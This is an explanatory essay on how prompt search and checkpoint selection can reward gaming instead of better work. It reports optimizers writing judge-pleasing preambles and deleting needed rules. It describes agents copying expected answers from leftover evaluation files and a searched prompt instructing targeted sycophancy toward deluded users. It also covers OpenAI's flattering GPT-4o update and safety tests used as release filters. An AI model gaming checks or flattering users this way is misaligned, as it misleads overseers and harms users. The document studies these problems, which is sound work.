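Training the prompt writer isn't always necessary. Bohe Chen took StablePrompt, which trains its prompt writer by reinforcement learning, and turned off the training but kept the sampling and selection. Accuracy on text classification was essentially unchanged, at 77.1% without training and 76.7% with it. Training helped by 1.8 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 4.4 points on a set of tasks where the writer has to infer an instruction from examples. The frozen writer made up this 4.4-point difference when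 the search ran for 100 passes through the data instead of 30.

The model that writes the prompts doesn't have to be stronger than the one that performs the tasks. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) describes a variant of GEPA in which the same frozen model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, performed the tasks and did all the revision. It completed 65% of the tasks in one test on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated apps, compared with 57% for ordinary GEPA under the same restriction.

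### One prompt through three rounds

Suppose the contract team sets up such a search. The program starts from the prompt "List every departure from the company's standard terms and explain the risk." In each round, the reviewers comment on a few rejected reports, and a frozen model uses their comments to write several revisions of the prompt. The team then tests the revisions on old contracts and keeps the one whose reports get the most approvals.

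| Round | Reviewer's comment | Line added in the winning revision | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | — | — | 60% |
| 1 | "I had to hunt for the liability cap." | "Begin with the three most serious risks, and put any liability cap first." | 68% |
| 2 | "Don't tell me a clause is unclear." | "State a firm conclusion on every clause." | 75% |
| 3 | "Our standard payment term is 45 days." | "The company's standard payment term is 45 days." | 79% |

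The prompt now contains a preferred layout, a preference for firm conclusions and a fact about the company. The weights of the model that writes the reports and the model that revised the prompt have not changed. Every report on a new contract will still reflect the reviewers' comments on earlier reports, because the model that writes them reads the revised prompt each time it runs.

The losing revisions also matter. Suppose one revision in round 2 included the line "If a clause is unclear, explain what information would settle it," but scored only 66%, so the program dropped it, even though it could well have been better for the company. Round 3 then starts from a prompt that already contains an instruction to reach firm conclusions, and every new revision keeps that instruction unless the writer happens to remove it. The search can't determine whether the instruction improves the reports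 or only makes them more agreeable, because that is a question about the metric.

Real prompts can grow far more than this. In GEPA's HotpotQA system, one prompt started as a simple instruction to write a query based on a question and a summary. The final version had several sections of advice, and its examples included a search for the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. In Chen's comparison, GEPA's prompts were three to five times as long as those from the simple method, which fits the idea that feedback leaves more in a prompt than selection alone does. Some optimizers can only add to a prompt. SIMBA, which *MEME* (2026) tested on systems with long-term memory, appends rules and examples and never deletes or changes the original instructions.

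The same kind of buildup occurs when people revise prompts by hand. In *Textual User Taste* (2026), a paper on a recommendation system, judge models scored seven successive versions of a prompt, and the factuality score rose from 7.7 to 8.6 out of ten.

Because the adaptation is in the prompt's text, a team can carry it to another model, perhaps without meaning to. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to develop prompts on Qwen3 8B alone, then gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 mini, whose average score rose by 9 points. If the contract team switches vendors and keeps its prompt, the new model's instructions will contain the old reviewers' preferences.

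## What prompt search finds when the metric can be gamed

A program that keeps whichever prompt scores best will also keep a prompt that raises the score without improving the work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report separate from Wahi's framework paper, gives examples from several months of automated prompt searches on contract analysis, legal compliance and code-quality assessment. It lists eleven ways the scores misled the search.

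### Explanations written for the judge

One search optimized the prompt of an agent that checks contract clauses against compliance rules. For each clause, human reviewers had recorded whether it broke a rule, which words were at fault and why. A judge model was supposed to pass the agent's explanation if it meant the same thing as the reviewer's.

The optimizer, the model that rewrites the agent's prompt, added an instruction to open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms that the judge tended to reward. Nobody had directed the optimizer to those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying faulty clauses didn't change.

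Wahi describes the gain as entirely "lexical camouflage". That may slightly overstate it, because he also reports that this kind of judge failed correct explanations for lacking an expected phrase. In one case, the agent and the human reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement. The agent said the contractor couldn't control revenue, the reviewer said the target belonged in a different type of contract, and the judge failed the agent. If many of the early failures were like this one, some of the explanations were already fine, and the new prompt only supplied the words the judge needed. We can't tell from the precision figure, because it measures which clauses the agent flagged, not how well it explained them. Either way, the 57-point rise in the score doesn't correspond to any known improvement in the agent's work.

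The percentages are probably also based on very few explanations. Most of the suites (sets of test cases) that score explanations have under 20 cases. At that size, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and no count out of 13 gives 80.0%, so the two runs must have scored different numbers of explanations.

### A broken prompt, a wrong label and a cached answer key

Wahi ran a second kind of search to improve a judge that rated codebases from 1 to 5. The search kept whichever instructions gave the lowest average error against reference ratings. At one point, the optimizer replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. Without the guide, the judge returned prose that contained no ratings, and the program that read its output recorded each missing rating as a 3. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the search kept the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught the problem.

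A program that gives every codebase the same score can have a lower average error than a working judge. Suppose experts rate four codebases 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a working judge gives them 4, 4, 5 and 4. The judge's average error is 1.25. A program that always answers 3 has an average error of 0.5, although it can't tell a good codebase from a bad one. The optimizer may have written the constant-score placeholder by accident while abbreviating a long document.

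In another case the optimizer followed feedback that was wrong. A program converted reviewers' comments into labels by looking for a particular string, and it marked a clause as compliant whenever the string was missing, even if the reviewer had written that the clause was not compliant. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law of its jurisdiction required. The agent correctly objected, but the scoring program counted this as a false alarm, so the optimizer deleted the tax-compliance rules from the prompt.

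A single wrong label can do this because the suites are small. If a suite has 17 cases, each is worth about six points, and removing the rule behind one "false alarm" gains those six points unless another case tests the same rule. An optimizer that reads the failed case is more likely to delete the rule than blind selection is, because it can identify which rule was responsible.

The largest false gain came from agents that could open files. In early runs, their workspaces still held the results of previous evaluations, including the expected answers. The agents found these files, looked up the current case and copied the answer. On a suite of 47 contract cases, they scored 100%. With the old files removed and no access to tools, the same system scored 68.1%. Across six suites, the runs with access to old results all scored 100%, and the clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

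A faulty test case exposed the copying. It required the agent to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal breach of policy. No agent would reach that answer by reading the contract honestly, but the agents with access to the files gave it.

Here the agents found the exploit while answering questions, not through any change to their prompts. But a prompt search would use those same scores. When every prompt reaches 100%, the search can't identify a better one, and when only some do, it will favour the prompts that lead the agent to look through files. Wahi's safeguards later rejected three revisions that told an agent to read files or run commands, though he doesn't say that those revisions were meant to find the answers.

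### How much weight the field report can bear

These are one author's observations of private systems that outsiders cannot rerun. Every agent and judge came from one model family. The suites range from 9 to 100 cases, and each pass rate comes from one run, although repeating an unchanged suite usually changed the result by at most one case. For the code-quality judge, human experts rated only 15 of the 54 codebases, and a model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39.

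Small samples matter less for the broken prompt and the cached answers than for other cases, because a reader can follow each mechanism from start to finish, and one clear instance is enough to show that such a thing can happen. None of the cases is good evidence of how often it happens. Wahi recorded what he came across while doing other work, and he warns against inferring frequencies from his list. His safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds of optimization, and none in the search on his largest suite.

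In his framework paper, Wahi cites the vocabulary and tax-rule cases as evidence of exploitation and lost capability, but he doesn't claim that they show quality first rising and then falling. The paper isn't independent confirmation because it cites the same incidents.

### Counting prompts that game their criteria

*PrefPO* reports how often optimizers engage in *prompt hacking*, its term for writing prompts that game the evaluation criteria instead of satisfying them. The test used 148 requests from IFEval, a benchmark in which a program can check whether a response follows the writing instructions. GPT-4o had failed each of these requests at least once in 20 attempts. The PrefPO method and TextGrad, which revises a prompt in response to written critiques, each used GPT-5 to rewrite every request so that GPT-4o would meet its conditions more reliably.

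A separate judge model, GPT-4.1, flagged 37.2% of PrefPO's prompts and 85.8% of TextGrad's for gaming the criteria. That would be about 55 and 127 of the 148.

Suppose a request asks for a summary of at least 300 words and GPT-4o keeps stopping at 280. Rewriting the prompt so that the model outlines its points first might fix this without gaming the length check. Rewriting it to demand 600 words would pass the check nearly every time, but the reader would get a summary twice as long as they wanted.

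The success rates don't show this difference. PrefPO's prompts met the conditions 82.4% of the time and TextGrad's 84.5%, a gap of about three requests. A team that chose between the two methods by score would pick TextGrad and get more than twice as many prompts that a judge considers gamed.

The exact rates are uncertain, because they depend on where one language model draws the line between gaming a condition and meeting it thoroughly. The setting also encouraged gaming, since each prompt served a single request and the feedback addressed that request's conditions directly. Tricks that suit one checklist are harder to use in a prompt that has to work on hundreds of different contracts, though Wahi's preamble shows that they are still possible.

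Similar behaviour occurs well beyond prompt search. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, and notes that language models can manipulate labelling systems to make their performance look as good as possible.

### Whether leaving the weights alone limits the damage

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared search over text with training in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. One might hope that search would find fewer exploits, since it can't change the model. They built 72 simulated settings, each with written rules and a score, and asked a model for strategies that would score well, without telling it to look for loopholes. In one setting, the score rewarded a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply, and the known loopholes included booking a flight to somewhere further away and getting off at the connection.

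In 32 of the settings, the rules came from real regulations with later corrections removed, so the researchers could check whether a method rediscovered the loopholes that those corrections had closed. Another 20 had invented rules with planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those invented rules into fictional worlds. Reinforcement learning updated the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. Three other methods had the same number of attempts and left the weights alone:

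- Best-of-n spent all its attempts in one pass, with no feedback.
- Iterative prompting showed the model a growing list of rules that closed the loopholes it had already used.
- A version of EvoPrompt combined and altered earlier candidates.

This is the share of known loopholes that each method found:

| Method | Real regulations | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
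| Iterative prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that methods without weight updates can't match reinforcement learning, but their results support this only on the real regulations. Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes there, and 91% of its strategies matched a known one, compared with 84% for best-of-n. On the invented rules it was level with EvoPrompt, and in the fictional worlds it scored more than eight points below best-of-n. Their explanation is that a planted loophole is quickly exhausted, whereas with real rules it helps to keep adapting after each loophole closes.

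The comparison has its own weaknesses. A language model simulated the consequences of each strategy and also decided which strategies matched which loopholes, although its matching agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. The methods also searched for strategies within a set of rules, which isn't quite the same as searching for a prompt to deploy. Still, a frozen model with enough attempts found roughly half of the loopholes, so freezing the weights does little to prevent a model from finding them.

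### Three tasks with a flaw built in

If prompt search finds many of the same exploits as training, its advantage may be that people can read them. Biddulph and Carroll argue this in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026). When reinforcement learning teaches a model to exploit a flaw in its reward, the strategy is stored in the weights, where it is hard to see, whereas a strategy found by prompt search has to be written in the prompt.

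They tested this with GEPA, the search method that revises prompts after reading the results of earlier ones, on three tasks whose reward they had deliberately made exploitable:

| Task | What the model does | What the flawed reward encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | Answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, half of which include a hint toward a wrong answer | Following the hint when there is one |
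| Targeted sycophancy | Advises simulated users with mistaken or speculative beliefs | Agreeing with users who trust AI advice and correcting those who don't |
| Word chains | Builds chains such as rock, roll, dice, then criticizes its own links | Claiming that every link is sound |

The word chains work because "rock and roll" and "roll the dice" are familiar phrases. A judge model reads the self-criticism before deciding whether each link is valid, so a model that points out a weak link may lose credit for that link.

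On the sycophancy task, GEPA produced a prompt that explicitly tells the model to search its stored memories of the user for signs of trust. Users who consult professionals or check facts count as skeptics, and the model should tell them that their suspicion is a delusion or a reaction to stress. Users who act on advice "without review" count as believers, and the model should tell them they are right. In the prompt's worked example, about someone who thinks their tiles are tracking them, the model tells a skeptic that there is no scientific evidence for this, but tells a believer that industrial surveillance is "a documented reality" and gives advice on signal-blocking pouches.

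Biddulph and Carroll then compared these prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. They checked whether GEPA's prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models mentioned it in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A significant majority of the prompts that led to frequent exploitation stated the strategy. Trained models with similar rates of exploitation mentioned it less consistently. This held on all three tasks. On the sycophancy task, the trained models' reasoning only sometimes stated that the model didn't share the user's belief, and very rarely mentioned sorting users by how trusting they were.

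The researchers chose tasks on which a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it first, and they expected the gap to be especially large there. Cheating on a programming task usually takes planning, which tends to show up in the reasoning, so prompts may have less of an advantage in that setting. Prompts also have the advantage that they apply to every input and a reviewer can read them before any input arrives, whereas a chain of thought covers only one answer and is available only after its input arrives.

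Readable prompts can also reveal what a reward contains. GEPA's sycophancy prompts often told the model to send skeptical users to a mental health professional, which matched a criterion in the reward that the response should suggest talking to a human. A developer who didn't know about that criterion could have learned of it from the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll suggest searching for prompts before training begins, to find and fix flaws in the reward.

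### Deleting the exploit

When a team can read the exploit in a prompt, it can try to remove it. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete only the parts of each optimized prompt that described exploiting the reward. This generally made the exploitation less frequent, lowered the flawed reward and raised the true reward. The optimized prompts also contained useful advice, such as how to structure a response, and much of it survived the edit.

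This result is encouraging, and training offers no equally direct way to remove one strategy and keep the others. But the researchers had advantages that most teams lack. They had built the flaw themselves, so they knew what to look for, and they could measure true quality to confirm that the deletion helped. The contract team can measure only its reviewers' approval. If it deletes "State a firm conclusion on every clause", its approval rate will probably fall, just as it would if the team deleted a good instruction, so the team can't use that rate to tell whether the deletion was a mistake.

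For the same reason, the team can't simply put the edited prompt back into the search. It now scores lower on the metric, so a revision that restores the deleted line will tend to win the next round. The team has to either delete the line after the last round or change the metric.

Prompt search also fell short of training on two of the three tasks, where no optimized prompt earned as much of the flawed reward as reinforcement learning did. Showing GEPA examples of a trained model's behaviour narrowed the gap, even when the examples left out the model's reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll propose using this to translate some of what a trained model has learned into a readable prompt. That could be useful, but a prompt can reproduce a model's behaviour without stating the rule the model follows.

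### What a reader can miss

The claim that prompt search is safer because people can read the resulting prompt depends on four assumptions, each of which can be wrong. It assumes that the prompt contains whatever the search exploited, that the text makes sense, that the reader will recognize the exploit, and that the reader can tell what the text will do.

An optimized prompt may not mention an exploit that the model was already using. In an early version of the word-chain task, the instructions asked the model to assess its links "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but it often wrote no self-criticism even before optimization. GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to skip the criticism, so the optimized prompt didn't necessarily mention the exploit. The researchers fixed this by telling the model to list as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. A contract team has no such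 easy fix. If the vendor's model already sounds overconfident, the search can reward that tone without adding an instruction about it, and the winning prompt will show no sign of the problem.

The final prompt also doesn't show what the search removed or rejected. A reviewer checking Wahi's compliance prompt for improper instructions would have found none, because the problem was missing tax rules. Likewise, the contract team's final prompt contains no trace of the rejected line about explaining what would settle an unclear clause. Comparing the prompt with earlier versions would reveal the missing tax rules but not the rejected line, which only ever appeared in a losing candidate. That comparison also requires someone to have kept the earlier versions, and *PrefPO* cites research in which practitioners left 78% of prompt changes undocumented.

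A prompt can encourage an exploit without instructing the model to use it. After the deletions in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, a few prompts still led the model to exploit the reward, though less often than before. In the multiple-choice task, some hints were fake grading scripts, and a leftover sentence telling the model it was "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. On the sycophancy task, advice to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model endorse users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of the unwanted behaviour could also cause it without any explanation. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person would probably notice such oddities. That seems plausible for "Quantum", but a note about a grading script is less suspicious in a product that has one.

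A reader may also see an entire exploit without recognizing it. When Liu and colleagues asked the model they had trained to criticize its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes that reinforcement learning had found, though the strategies were written in ordinary English. It was fairly reliable at flagging strategies that used openly legal or ethical language, but did poorly on those that exploited an ambiguous procedure. In longer runs, as the list of closed loopholes grew, the strategies often kept the same mechanism and adopted the wording of the new rules. This is only indirect evidence about prompts because the strategies came from training, but a human reviewer would face a similar task.

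A reader can't always tell from a rule's text whether it is sound or overfits the test. Wahi gives the example of a contract rule with a specific limit. The rule is sound if the limit comes from a published standard, but it overfits if the optimizer inferred the limit from three failed cases that happened to exceed it. The wording may be the same either way, so the reader has to know where the limit came from.

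The most direct evidence that reading isn't enough comes from Wahi's own system, where a language model reviewed proposed revisions that had passed a set of mechanical checks. It judged whether each was general, well formed and workable. Six of the revisions it approved made the agent measurably worse when the system reran the tests, and one of them lowered a suite's score from 88.9% to 33.3%. An experienced person might have caught some of these, but a prompt's effect can depend on small details of placement. When Wahi wanted to stop an agent from calling tools it didn't have, he put a polite instruction at the end of the prompt, but the agent followed an earlier one that told it to use them. The fix worked only after he moved the new instruction to the top of the relevant section and stated that it took priority. GEPA's trivia about honey and the Nile was also easy to read, but few people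 would have predicted from it that a model would stop filling in its answers.

Long prompts make all of this harder. For one IFEval request, TextGrad's prompt was 4,002 characters long and PrefPO's was 350, yet both passed every time. Biddulph and Carroll tested removing the parts of a prompt that contribute nothing to the reward, because this padding makes prompts harder to read.

Finally, some searches produce text that makes no sense. Methods such as GCG, which uses gradients to choose each piece of text, can steer a model with what looks like random characters. RLPrompt, which trains its prompt writer by reinforcement learning, produces ungrammatical prompts that still work. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless somebody trains the prompt writer to produce it. Training the writer only to raise the score could have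 that effect, because it doesn't reward clarity. The more a developer trains the writer this way, the less they can count on being able to read its prompts.

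## Choosing among checkpoints and model versions

A team that picks a prompt can at least read what it has picked, but a developer choosing between two checkpoints has to judge them mainly by how they behave in tests. Developers make this kind of choice at several stages:

| Stage | What differs between the candidates | What developers usually compare |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | How long a single run has trained | A score on examples outside the training data |
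| Random seeds | Chance details, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples | Benchmark scores |
| Hyperparameter sweep | Settings such as the size of each training step | Benchmark or reward-model scores |
| Release candidates | Training data, reward signals or whole recipes | Benchmarks, safety tests and A/B tests |

As with prompts, selection achieves more when the candidates differ more. The best of 12 draws from a bell curve averages 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. If 12 seeds produce models whose approval rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, keeping the best gains about 1.6 points. If 12 training recipes produce models with a standard deviation of 5 points, the gain is about 8 points. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run tend to be very similar because each starts from the weights of the one before, so 100 saved checkpoints offer far fewer than 100 real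 alternatives.

### Stopping when another score peaks

Early stopping is a standard way to avoid training a model for too long. The developer trains the model to raise one score, tracks a different score during training, and keeps the checkpoint where the tracked score was highest. The tracked score influences the final weights even though it is not used to update them, as can also happen in population-based training. The procedure therefore favours models that do well on both scores.

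Suppose the vendor in the contract example trains a model against an automatic grader and asks the legal department's reviewers to rate five checkpoints:

| Training steps | Grader's score | Reviewers' approval | Clauses assessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52 | 60% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 63 | 68% | 78% |
| 3,000 | 71 | 74% | 81% |
| 4,000 | 77 | 79% | 77% |
| 5,000 | 81 | 76% | 70% |

Without early stopping, the vendor would ship the last checkpoint, which assesses 70% of clauses correctly. Stopping when reviewers' approval peaks raises this to 77%. But the vendor still misses the most accurate checkpoint and ships one that reviewers like better, even though no gradient step used their ratings.

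Some alignment researchers object to calling this optimization for both scores, because no gradient flows from the tracked score and a choice among 12 seeds carries very little information. As with prompts, that is too little information to create a new behaviour but enough to choose between existing ones. The vendor's five checkpoints differ by 11 points in accuracy, and the tracked score determines which of them customers get.

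Early stopping also requires the two scores to make different mistakes. If the grader and the reviewers overrate confident prose to the same degree, approval will still be rising at step 5,000 and the vendor will see no reason to stop.

### How OpenAI chose a flattering version of GPT-4o

Something similar happened with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose the update. Engineers made many versions with slightly different recipes. OpenAI picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then ran A/B tests on those. According to four employees, users preferred the responses from one version, which staff called HH, and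 were more likely to come back to it daily.

According to OpenAI's own account, its offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of examples, "generally looked good" before the launch, and A/B tests suggested that users liked the model. But experienced staff also talk to each new model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some of them had said that this one felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh a few people's impressions against favourable numbers. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

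The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, people who talked to the model noticed a problem that the scores didn't show.

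We can't tell from this case how much flattery comes from selection alone, because OpenAI also used thumbs-up data as a reward in training. OpenAI's explanations mostly concern training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams investigating HH blamed training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

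We could separate the two channels if we knew how flattering the other candidates were:

change in flattery = (average candidate − old version) + (chosen version − average candidate).

Suppose the old version flattered users in 20% of conversations, the candidates in the A/B tests averaged 35%, and HH reached 45%. The new training would then account for 15 points of the increase and the final choice for 10. OpenAI's two accounts give no such figures. If all the candidates were about equally flattering, choosing HH added almost nothing to the increase, though the company missed a chance to reject the whole batch.

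Both the training and the A/B tests included user ratings, so the final check shared a weakness with the training signal. A different kind of test, such as whether the model corrects a user's false belief, would have been more likely to catch the problem.

### What happened to the alternatives

Going back to an earlier version was also a choice among checkpoints. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI restored a March update called GG. OpenAI described this version as having more balanced responses, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. The company didn't want to go back any further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so some of the flattery stayed in the product.

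This can happen whenever a developer chooses between whole checkpoints, because the developer can't remove one behavior from a set of weights the way they might delete a line from a prompt.

Users' approval kept influencing which versions survived. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that users objected so strongly that the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and didn't retire it until February 2026. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

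After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5 was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor.

A model version that flatters less can be worse in other ways. In late October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than the August model. Its score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 on a set of health questions, and from 51.7 to 48.7 on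 a mental health test. OpenAI's release note didn't compare how much the versions flatter, so outsiders can't tell how much flattery fell as errors rose.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Developers also choose between versions using public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of estimating strength from head-to-head results:

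probability that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + 10^((score_j − score_i)/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points to winning about 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies were testing many private versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishing the score of only one. They collected about 5,800 match-ups between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

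To estimate the benefit, the paper simulates a family of variants whose true scores average 1200 and records the best score found as the number of variants grows. It reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points with 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points with 20 in another. Drawing more variants from the same distribution can't lower the expected best score, so at least one figure must be wrong or come from a different setup. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65, while a gain of 50 points from 20 requires only about 27.

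The researchers also tried it on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The operators, who now call the platform Arena, published a reply. They said that the simulated gains depend entirely on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily, and that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than normal statistical noise. By their analysis, choosing among 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and this gain shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. They denied favouring large companies and said that anyone may test private variants, subject to capacity, under a policy published in March 2024.

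Arena is right about the identical copies. Each score had a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11, so a 17-point gap between two identical models is unremarkable. But a developer can exploit this noise, because with the same standard error, the luckiest of 27 identical models would score about 20 points above its true strength. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants fits a standard error of about 5, which is expected with more votes. So the two sides disagree less about luck than it first appears.

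The larger gain probably comes from real differences between variants. The 38-point gap between the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B is about 2.2 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance, although it is only one pair. Singh and colleagues say a developer typically ends up with several variants of similar overall quality that do well on different tasks. The developer can then choose the official model based on a clear leaderboard lead.

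New votes won't remove that kind of gain, and Arena doesn't think they should. It says any non-trivial boost "has to come from substantial model improvements", and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators said that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This defence is reasonable if votes reflect quality, but users preferred HH, and new voters with the same tastes would presumably have preferred it too.

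Even if the votes are a perfect measure, private testing makes comparisons between companies less fair. Suppose one company's variants average 1200 with a standard deviation of 25, and a rival's average 1230. If the first company tests 27 variants and publishes the best, it can expect a score of about 1250, while the rival can expect 1230 if it submits only one. The first company's published model really is better liked, but its score is higher because the company had more variants to choose from.

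Testing variants also gives a company more data for training. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the proportion of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. But it shows how a company could use the same leaderboard to train and select a model.

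Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena instead said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. This addresses scores that were high by luck, but a developer can still gain by testing many variants and releasing the one voters like most.

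### Safety tests as a filter

A safety test also selects checkpoints if failing it can block a release. Suppose 10% of a developer's candidate models are unsound, meaning that they would behave in ways the developer doesn't intend once released. The test catches 80% of the unsound models and passes 95% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates:

1. 100 are unsound, and 20 of these pass.
2. 900 are sound, and 855 of these pass.
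3. So 875 pass, of which 20, or 2.3%, are unsound.

If a developer independently trains a new model each time one fails, and releases the first that passes, the chance that the released model is unsound is still 2.3%. Each new candidate comes from the same population, and the test works equally well on it.

But if the developer keeps altering models until they pass, the test may get worse at distinguishing sound models from unsound ones. If it now catches only 20% of the 100 unsound models, the other 80 pass along with the 855 sound ones, and 8.6% of the passing models are unsound.

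| Share of unsound models the test catches | Share of passing models that are unsound |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 4.5% |
| 40% | 6.6% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 10.0% |

In the last row, sound and unsound models pass equally often, so the test does nothing.

Real developers probably do something between redrawing and altering. A large training run is expensive, so a company whose model fails is more likely to train it further than to start again. The model may really improve if the extra training addresses the cause of the failure, but the catch rate falls if the training mostly teaches the model to answer the test questions well.

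### When the candidates share a flaw

The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that candidates are independent. Different runs at one company often share most of their data, code and methods, so if one is unsound, the others may be too. A commenter on *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes a similar point about ideas for training aligned AI, which may mostly work or mostly fail together.

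Take an extreme case. There is a 90% chance that the company's approach always produces sound models and a 10% chance that it always produces unsound ones. The test is the same as before, and the company keeps trying until a model passes or it runs out of attempts. This is the chance that a model released this way is unsound:

| Attempts allowed | Independent candidates | Candidates that share one fate |
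|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 9.0% |
| No limit | 2.3% | 10% |

With unlimited attempts, some model always passes eventually, so the test no longer filters anything out. But the failures are still informative. If two models fail and a third passes, there is an 86% chance that the third is unsound, because a sound approach would very rarely produce two failures in a row. A company that reports only that its released model passed leaves out the earlier failures, which are the most important evidence.

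### Choosing the most popular model that passes

A developer usually has several models that pass its tests, and chooses among them on some other basis. OpenAI chose HH roughly this way, using tests of intelligence and safety to rule out some candidates and users' preferences to choose among the rest.

If the second choice is unrelated to soundness, the 2.3% figure doesn't change. But suppose ten independent candidates pass and users always prefer any unsound one, perhaps because it flatters them. The chance that the winner is unsound is then 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21%, which is twice the rate before any testing. This is the worst case, since users won't always prefer the unsound model, but running the safety test first doesn't help, because users can still choose an unsound model that passes it.

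### Validating against a test and training against it

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for keeping a safety test out of training because drawing a new model is different from altering an existing one. It illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers on the street and asks them to translate a sentence. The first to succeed probably does speak French. Bob uses the same test but lets people prepare for it. He puts up a poster promising the money to anyone who can say the sentence in French at the next corner, so the first passer-by looks it up.

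The essay concludes that using a misalignment detector in training is "doomed" but using one for validation is a good idea. It acknowledges that developers can still overfit to a validation test, but says this is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting in training.

Validation may still achieve little. According to the essay, if only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Using several tests could help, provided that they miss different unsound models. In the worked example, adding a second, independent test as good as the first reduces the unsound share of passing models from 2.3% to 0.5%.

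There is also a serious argument for sometimes training on the test. The odds that a passing model is sound are

odds before the test × (share of sound models that pass ÷ share of unsound models that pass).

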